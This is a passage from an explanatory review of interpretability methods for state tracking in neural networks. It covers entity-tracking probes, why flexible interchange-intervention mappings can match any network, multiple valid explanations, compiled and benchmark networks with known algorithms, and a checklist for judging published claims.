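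The failure was clearer on longer sequences. A version without position encodings got 99 per cent of sequences right at 20 inputs, the longest length in training, but only 53 per cent at 23 and none at 30. An LSTM got every sequence right at every length tested. An automaton applies the same table at step 30 as at step 3, so the network as a whole does not implement one. The model may still have learned the table correctly but failed to find the 30th input in the list, which it must do before it can look anything up.

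### Models with no training on the task

Experiments on ordinary pretrained models have found less orderly methods. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", then had them complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Under the task's specification, removing an object from a box changes only that box's contents.

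Probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last word of the prompt predicted whether a mentioned object was in the queried box with almost 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was about 50. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30 per cent. The box's earlier contents did not become readable in earlier layers, though they would have if the model applied one instruction per layer. The model seems to gather the relevant facts only once it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues suspect that their result differs from that of Li and colleagues because their prompts name every object, so a model can retrieve the names without tracking the changes.

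They also found that the model marks a removed object at the word for the object, and that the mark makes the object less likely as an answer for any box. This rule gives the right answers on the original test data, in which each object appears only once. It should fail when the box matters, so they wrote new prompts to check. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
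|---|---|---|
| The instruction removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the instruction removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The instructions remove a peach and then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark in CodeLlama's best single layer brought the object back in 66, 73 and 24 per cent of the failures, respectively. A second mark, at the box's number, was just as readable and would have supported the correct rule, but erasing it did not bring removed objects back. The larger model's near-perfect score on the last row suggests that it can somehow take order into account.

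Swapping objects between boxes is closer to the shuffling task. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told to swap the contents of R and S, and is then asked what is in R. It could update its record of the boxes at the swap, or keep the original record and work out where to look when it reaches the question.

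Interchange interventions on Gemma and Llama models favoured the second account. Information about the sock passed from its first mention to the answer without going through an updated Box R. In Gemma-2-9B, Oh and Demberg then replaced the attention pattern of one group of heads with the same heads' pattern from a second prompt, which pointed to the other position. The score for the rabbit, the object at that position in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. When the second prompt instead changed the objects but not the position, the score for the new object rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore carry the location of the answer rather than the answer.

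A circuit of 38 attention heads, out of the model's 672, was enough for 89 per cent accuracy, while random sets of the same size got 34 per cent, about the rate of guessing among three objects. The main test involves a single swap, so it doesn't show how these models would combine a long series of swaps.

### Putting the whole procedure in the prompt

A prompt can also contain the complete specification. *TempoBench* (2025) writes out automata as text, including one with 17 states and 72 transitions, and trains models to trace them step by step. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2026) describes a machine in the prompt and asks a language model to carry out one transition per turn and write out the new tape each time. In both cases, the text the model writes can contain the state, so a correct result does not necessarily mean that the model tracks the state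 internally.

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to put an explicit automaton or an ELIZA-like script into a current model's prompt and compare the model's activations with it. The closest is the experiment in which Shih and colleagues edited a written state inside 7-billion-parameter models. In a further test, they copied in a state from another sequence, where a different move had followed it. The model applied the current move to the copied state 80 per cent of the time for one machine and about 90 per cent for the other, instead of repeating what came next in the other sequence.

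Friedman and colleagues suggested prompting a language model with ELIZA's rules but did not try it, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. A test could start with an invented script, since a current model has probably seen DOCTOR's replies in training. The prompt would give the templates, the replies and the rule for rotating the replies. Researchers could then repeat the cycle test by replacing one earlier reply. They would also have to control whether the model reasons in writing before it answers, because it could count the matches again in that text. Comparing activations would require a model with open weights.

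The two ELIZA mechanisms would probably differ in difficulty for current models. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on the class of problems that includes the gridworld, but their performance fell to chance on the class that includes parity and the response cycle once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. If a model kept its place in ELIZA's cycle through a conversation of that length, it would more likely be reading its last reply than counting the user's sentences.

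## Checking that the test could have failed

An interchange intervention depends on a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables, and researchers usually search for the mapping with the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If the search covers enough mappings, it will find one that scores well no matter what the network computes, and a high IIA then shows only that the search was flexible.

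### A lookup table that matches any network

Take a gridworld with states 0 to 3 and a network with random weights that has never been near it. Suppose each sequence of moves gives this network a different activation, which for simplicity is a single number:

| Moves so far | Activation | Correct state |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.31 | 1 |
| R L | 0.58 | 0 |
| L R | 0.12 | 1 |
| R R | 0.94 | 2 |

Although the activations have nothing to do with the states, a researcher who stores the last two columns as a lookup table can "read" the state from the activation without error. The researcher can also extend the table to handle interventions. To put the network in state 2, the researcher finds any unused activation from which the later layers output 2 and adds it to the table as another code for state 2. Every swap then has the effect that the gridworld automaton predicts.

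All the knowledge of the gridworld is in the table, because the researcher ran the automaton to fill in the last column. The network supplied only a different number for each sequence and some way of producing each answer. The table is useless for a new sequence such as L L R, because it doesn't contain that sequence's activation.

### Why a match always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such a mapping exists for almost any network and algorithm. They make five assumptions:

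- **Inputs.** One could list all possible inputs in order, as one can with finite strings of text.
- **Distinct activations.** Different inputs give different activations at every layer. They prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- **Size.** The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable in a suitable order and at least one spare neuron per layer.
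- **Accuracy.** The network solves the task.

The proof builds the mapping one layer at a time. Since different inputs give different activations, each activation identifies its input. The mapping turns each activation into a new list of numbers, any one of which is enough to identify the input. This is possible because there are far more real numbers than inputs. The input determines every variable in the algorithm, so any variable can be looked up in a table from any one of these numbers.

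A swap combines numbers from different inputs, often into a list that no input produces. The mapping then has to turn this list back into an activation so that the run can continue. It can use any spare activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees enough of them.

The theorem covers only algorithms with the same outputs as the network, so a parity network does not count as implementing a gridworld. The summary people sometimes give, "every network implements every algorithm", is therefore slightly too strong. But researchers want interchange interventions to distinguish between algorithms with the same outputs, such as flipping a bit and counting, which both compute parity.

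### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem does not show that a search would find such a mapping from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues ran the search. They replaced the rotation that DAS learns with a small reversible neural network, which can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With a linear mapping, IIA was lower in the network's third layer, which might suggest where the network stores its comparisons. With the flexible mapping, IIA was close to perfect at every layer, and it was above 80 per cent even in a network with random weights.

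They then used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. The flexible mapping reached 100 per cent IIA in untrained models of every size, although the two smallest models cannot do the task even after full training. The largest model began to succeed around training step 3,000, but the flexible mapping had scored almost perfectly from the start. The linear mapping's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

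When they fitted the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find one that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the flexible mapping was still perfect and the linear one did fairly well. The mapping for the untrained model had probably memorised facts about particular names, much as the lookup table stores particular sequences. The original test had already used new sentences, so testing on new examples is not enough if they contain the same parts as the old ones.

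### Does an arbitrary mapping count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition of computation, physical objects trivially run programs. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under an arbitrary mapping, because the mapping shows how to control the network. But they object that such a claim may explain very little.

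Their example again involves two pairs of objects. The algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and checks whether the two results agree. A different circuit might compare the first pair and then compute the final answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the second pair separately. A mapping can still recover the missing comparison from the first result and the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. Under this mapping the circuit implements the algorithm, but changing the result for the first pair alone would also require rewriting the rule that produces the final answer.

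Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child uses the three-step algorithm to solve the task for shapes and faces, and can tell up arrows from down arrows, the child should also be able to solve it for arrows. A mapping that works only for the cases used to build it does not support this kind of prediction.

This standard fits the experiment with new names, where only the trained model's mapping carried over. But researchers cannot use it to decide in advance which mappings to allow. The three philosophers of computation expect that choice to differ between systems and tasks, and Sutter and colleagues also recommend deciding case by case. Researchers therefore have to show, for each search, that it could have failed.

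### Several algorithms in one network

Restricting the mapping to whole neurons does not guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. A search of formulas up to a fixed depth found 56 ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p".

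The researchers tested two of these algorithms and found perfect IIA for both, with 159 mappings in total. They also found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR on its own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (mappings with perfect IIA) rose from eight to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

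XOR has only four possible inputs, so a test has few chances to tell two algorithms apart. A gridworld with 100 moves offers many more, but a larger task does not necessarily solve the problem. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers still contained 3,209 parts that could each tell the digits apart.

Looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either. The study suggests that researchers could instead accept several explanations if all of them help to predict and control the network. That suggestion is harder to accept when the explanations make different predictions about new cases, as ELIZA's two cycle mechanisms do after an edit to an earlier reply.

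Sometimes a different intervention can show which of two methods a network uses. Suppose a one-layer parity network counts 1s, and researchers replace its count at step 4 with the count from another input. The answer becomes the parity of the other input's count. Swapping the bit in a network that flips a bit at each 1 would give the same answer, so the result fits both methods. Researchers can distinguish them by swapping the value at step 3 and checking the answer at step 4. The new value carries forward in the bit-flipping network but has no effect in the counting network, which computes each count afresh from the inputs.

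### Real mechanisms that a test misses

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a network lacks a mechanism when it has one. Suppose eight attention heads all find the last wall in a gridworld. Each adds 1 to a total if the wall was on the right and subtracts 1 if it was on the left, and the sign of the total determines the network's answer. If researchers swap any one head's output from +1 to −1, the total falls from 8 to 6 and the answer stays the same, although swapping five together would reverse it. Such redundancy is plausible in the ELIZA models, where most heads in the final layer behaved alike.

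The network may also store a value in a form that the search does not cover. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence, which encode each symbol as a direction and its position as a size along that direction. If a symbol occurs twice, both copies lie on the same line, so a linear search cannot swap one without disturbing the other.

A more flexible search could find this kind of code, but it would also find algorithms that are not there. Sutter and colleagues had this problem with networks trained on a logical formula. For one algorithm, the linear score in the later layers rose early in training and then fell, while the flexible score stayed almost perfect. They suggest that the networks first stored the algorithm's variables in a simple form and later moved to a non-linear one. That may be right, but the high flexible score cannot confirm it,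 because the flexible mapping often scored above 80 per cent in untrained networks on the same task.

A search can also go wrong. In one of five versions of the largest Pythia model, each trained from a different random seed, even the flexible mapping failed, although that version had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the search well enough. A low score is therefore good evidence against an algorithm only if the same search succeeds on a network known to contain that algorithm.

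### Making a false match harder

Researchers can limit the mapping to a few directions and fix that number before they search. They should also report how the score changes as they make the mapping more flexible. Linear mappings are less likely to learn the task themselves, but they still can. In the Pythia experiments, some linear mappings had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they had learned part of the task. Comparing these two numbers takes no extra experiments.

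The test inputs should differ in kind from those used to find the mapping. For the gridworld, researchers could fit the mapping on sequences that enter states 1 and 2 by a right move and test it on sequences that enter them by a left move. A mapping that encoded the last move instead of the state would fail this test.

A wrong-specification control is useful only if the false algorithm often disagrees with the true one on the test inputs. In the binary-increment study, the OR control rarely disagreed with the true algorithm. Repeating the search on an untrained network of the same size shows how much information the input and the architecture provide without learning.

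### Networks with a known algorithm

A more direct check is to build a network around a chosen algorithm and see whether the method finds it.

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP into the weights of a decoder-only transformer. Friedman and colleagues used RASP for parts of their ELIZA construction. Tracr first breaks the program into operations and works out which values each one can produce. It gives each result its own directions in the residual stream, so that no two results overlap. It turns operations on a single position into MLPs, and operations that gather information from other positions into attention heads. It then arranges these parts in layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on, and fills in the weights.

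For example, Tracr could compile a program that computes the share of 1s so far, which is the first half of the parity counter. It would produce an MLP that writes 1 at every position with the symbol 1 and 0 elsewhere. A head in the next layer would attend evenly to the positions so far, average these values and write the result in another direction. Researchers would know what every direction meant because the compiler had assigned it.

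Tracr networks are much tidier than trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero. Their features never share directions, whereas features in trained networks are thought to overlap. A tool that just followed the non-zero weights could do very well on Tracr networks but be no help with trained ones.

*InterpBench* is a set of 86 transformers that combine a known algorithm with more natural weights. For 85 of them, the algorithm comes from a Tracr program. Gupta and colleagues choose which head or MLP should carry each variable, then train a new network to reduce three kinds of error:

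- **Behaviour.** The network should give the right output on ordinary inputs.
- **Interchange.** Swapping an assigned part should change the output as the algorithm predicts.
- **Strictness.** Swapping any other part should leave the output unchanged.

Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the part assigned to it holds 3x. Two other parts hold x and −x, which cancel out. The output is correct, and so is the result of swapping the assigned part. But swapping only the part that holds x changes the output, and the strictness error penalises this because the algorithm doesn't include that part.

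The main networks trained until they passed every interchange and strictness check on the validation data. In networks trained without the strictness error, some parts outside the intended algorithm had large effects on the output. Gupta and colleagues also disabled parts of their own networks, Tracr networks and ordinarily trained networks. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the accuracy of their networks followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of the Tracr networks did.

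These networks each perform only one task, so they have too few features to show much overlap. Training also forces each variable into a place that the researchers chose, whereas ordinary training may spread a variable over several places. A method that fails on *InterpBench* is therefore unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but a method that passes may still fail on an ordinary network.

The same approach could help with ELIZA, though this is a proposal, not a published experiment. Researchers could train one network to choose a reassembly rule by counting earlier matches, and another to choose the rule that follows the one used in the last reply. They could then check whether they can correctly identify each network's mechanism by editing transcripts and swapping activations.

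### A state machine that appears without training

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, combined several controls in one experiment. He trained two-layer transformers to predict the output of hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. The hidden Markov models came in three versions with the same probabilities of moving between states. In the easy version, three of the states each produce one particular symbol at least 72 per cent of the time. In the hard version, no state produces any symbol more than 25 per cent of the time. He trained five networks on each version, and all 15 predicted almost as well as possible.

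He sorted the activations after the second layer into four clusters and used labelled sequences to match each cluster to a hidden state. With the clusters fixed, he counted how often new sequences moved from one cluster to another and compared these frequencies with the true probabilities. The table gives the average KL divergence between the two, which is 0 for a perfect match. Treating all four next states as equally likely would give about 0.37.

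| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled states from the trained network | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the untrained network scores nearly as well as the trained one. This is probably because the latest symbol is usually enough to identify the state, and even random weights produce different activations for different symbols. The easy result is therefore not strong evidence that the network learned the state machine, even though the score is much higher than with shuffled or random states. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where it improved the score by an average of 0.049.

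Interventions also became less specific as the symbols became less informative. X replaced an activation with the average for a chosen cluster and measured the distance between the network's prediction and the prediction for the matching state. In the medium version, the correct cluster reduced this distance from 0.385 to 0.188, while a wrong cluster left it at 0.394. In the hard version, the correct cluster reduced it from 0.039 to 0.0223, which would have looked like a success on its own, but a wrong cluster reduced it almost as much, to 0.0228.

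The networks still made nearly optimal predictions in the hard version. When symbols reveal little about the state, the best predictor keeps a probability for each of the four states instead of settling on one. Four clusters are then too coarse a description, even though the process that generated the data has four states.

A second set of transition probabilities gave the same overall pattern. However, the networks were small, and the method had the correct number of states and labels to match them. X had not planned the untrained comparison of transitions and added it after the main experiment, but it completely changed the conclusion for the easy version.

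### What an analyst has to show

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, called axioms, for claiming that a network follows an algorithm. The analyst divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of stages. A function α reads the algorithm's values from the network's activations, and a function γ turns values back into activations. For the gridworld, the stages could be computing the running totals, finding the last wall and working out the state.

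- **Prefix equivalence.** Run the algorithm from the start to any stage. Its values should match those that α reads from the network at the same stage.
- **Component equivalence.** Read the running totals from the network and use the algorithm to find the last wall. The result should match the wall that α reads from the network's next stage.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Run the algorithm up to any stage, use γ to turn the result into an activation, and let the network finish. The final answer should not change.
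- **Component replaceability.** Do the same but replace only one stage, using values read from the network as its input.

Each condition has an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which it fails. The stages need testing together as well as separately because small errors can add up. If three stages each fail on 5 per cent of inputs, the whole algorithm could fail on as many as 15 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known earlier analysis of modular addition tested its stages only separately.

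They applied the conditions to a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula joins clauses of two terms, as in "(a or b) and (b or not c)", and theirs had ten clauses and up to five variables. The network was right 99.76 per cent of the time. They interpret the first layer as grouping the text into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer as responding to formulas that particular assignments of true and false satisfy. On this interpretation, the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

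They described the neurons in two ways. The simple version lists assignments for each neuron, any one of which activates it. The detailed version uses decision trees, in which some assignments can also make a neuron less active.

| | First layer | Neurons, simple version | Neurons, detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's values differ from the network's | under 0.01% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacement changes the final answer | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

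The simple version predicted the neurons less accurately, but replacing the neurons with it changed fewer answers. Testing only the final answers would therefore have favoured the less accurate account of the network.

Some of these scores depend on choices in α and γ. For the first layer, Palumbo and colleagues treated "a or b" and "b or a" as the same clause, which is reasonable because order makes no difference to the logic. If the order has to match, the error rises to 84.9 per cent. Their choice for the neurons is harder to justify, since they counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but γ set active neurons to 2. Without this boost, replacement changed 13.5 per cent of answers for the simple version and 24.9 per cent for the detailed one. The yes-or-no description therefore leaves out some information about how strongly the neurons respond.

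Palumbo and colleagues say their conditions are necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The conditions do not limit α or γ, so a large enough lookup table could satisfy them on the inputs it covers. An analyst therefore also needs the other controls.

### A checklist for published claims

A claim that a network matches an algorithm is stronger if the answer to more of these questions is yes:

1. Did the researchers name the algorithm's intermediate values before they searched for them?
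2. Did they limit the mapping in advance and report how the score depends on that limit?
3. Did the mapping work on kinds of input that the search had not used?
4. Did the same search fail on an untrained network of the same size?
5. Did it fail for false algorithms that often disagree with the true one on the test inputs?
6. Did they test rival algorithms that give the same outputs?
7. Did the method find the right algorithm in a network built to contain it?
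8. Did the algorithm match the network when they ran its stages together as well as one at a time?
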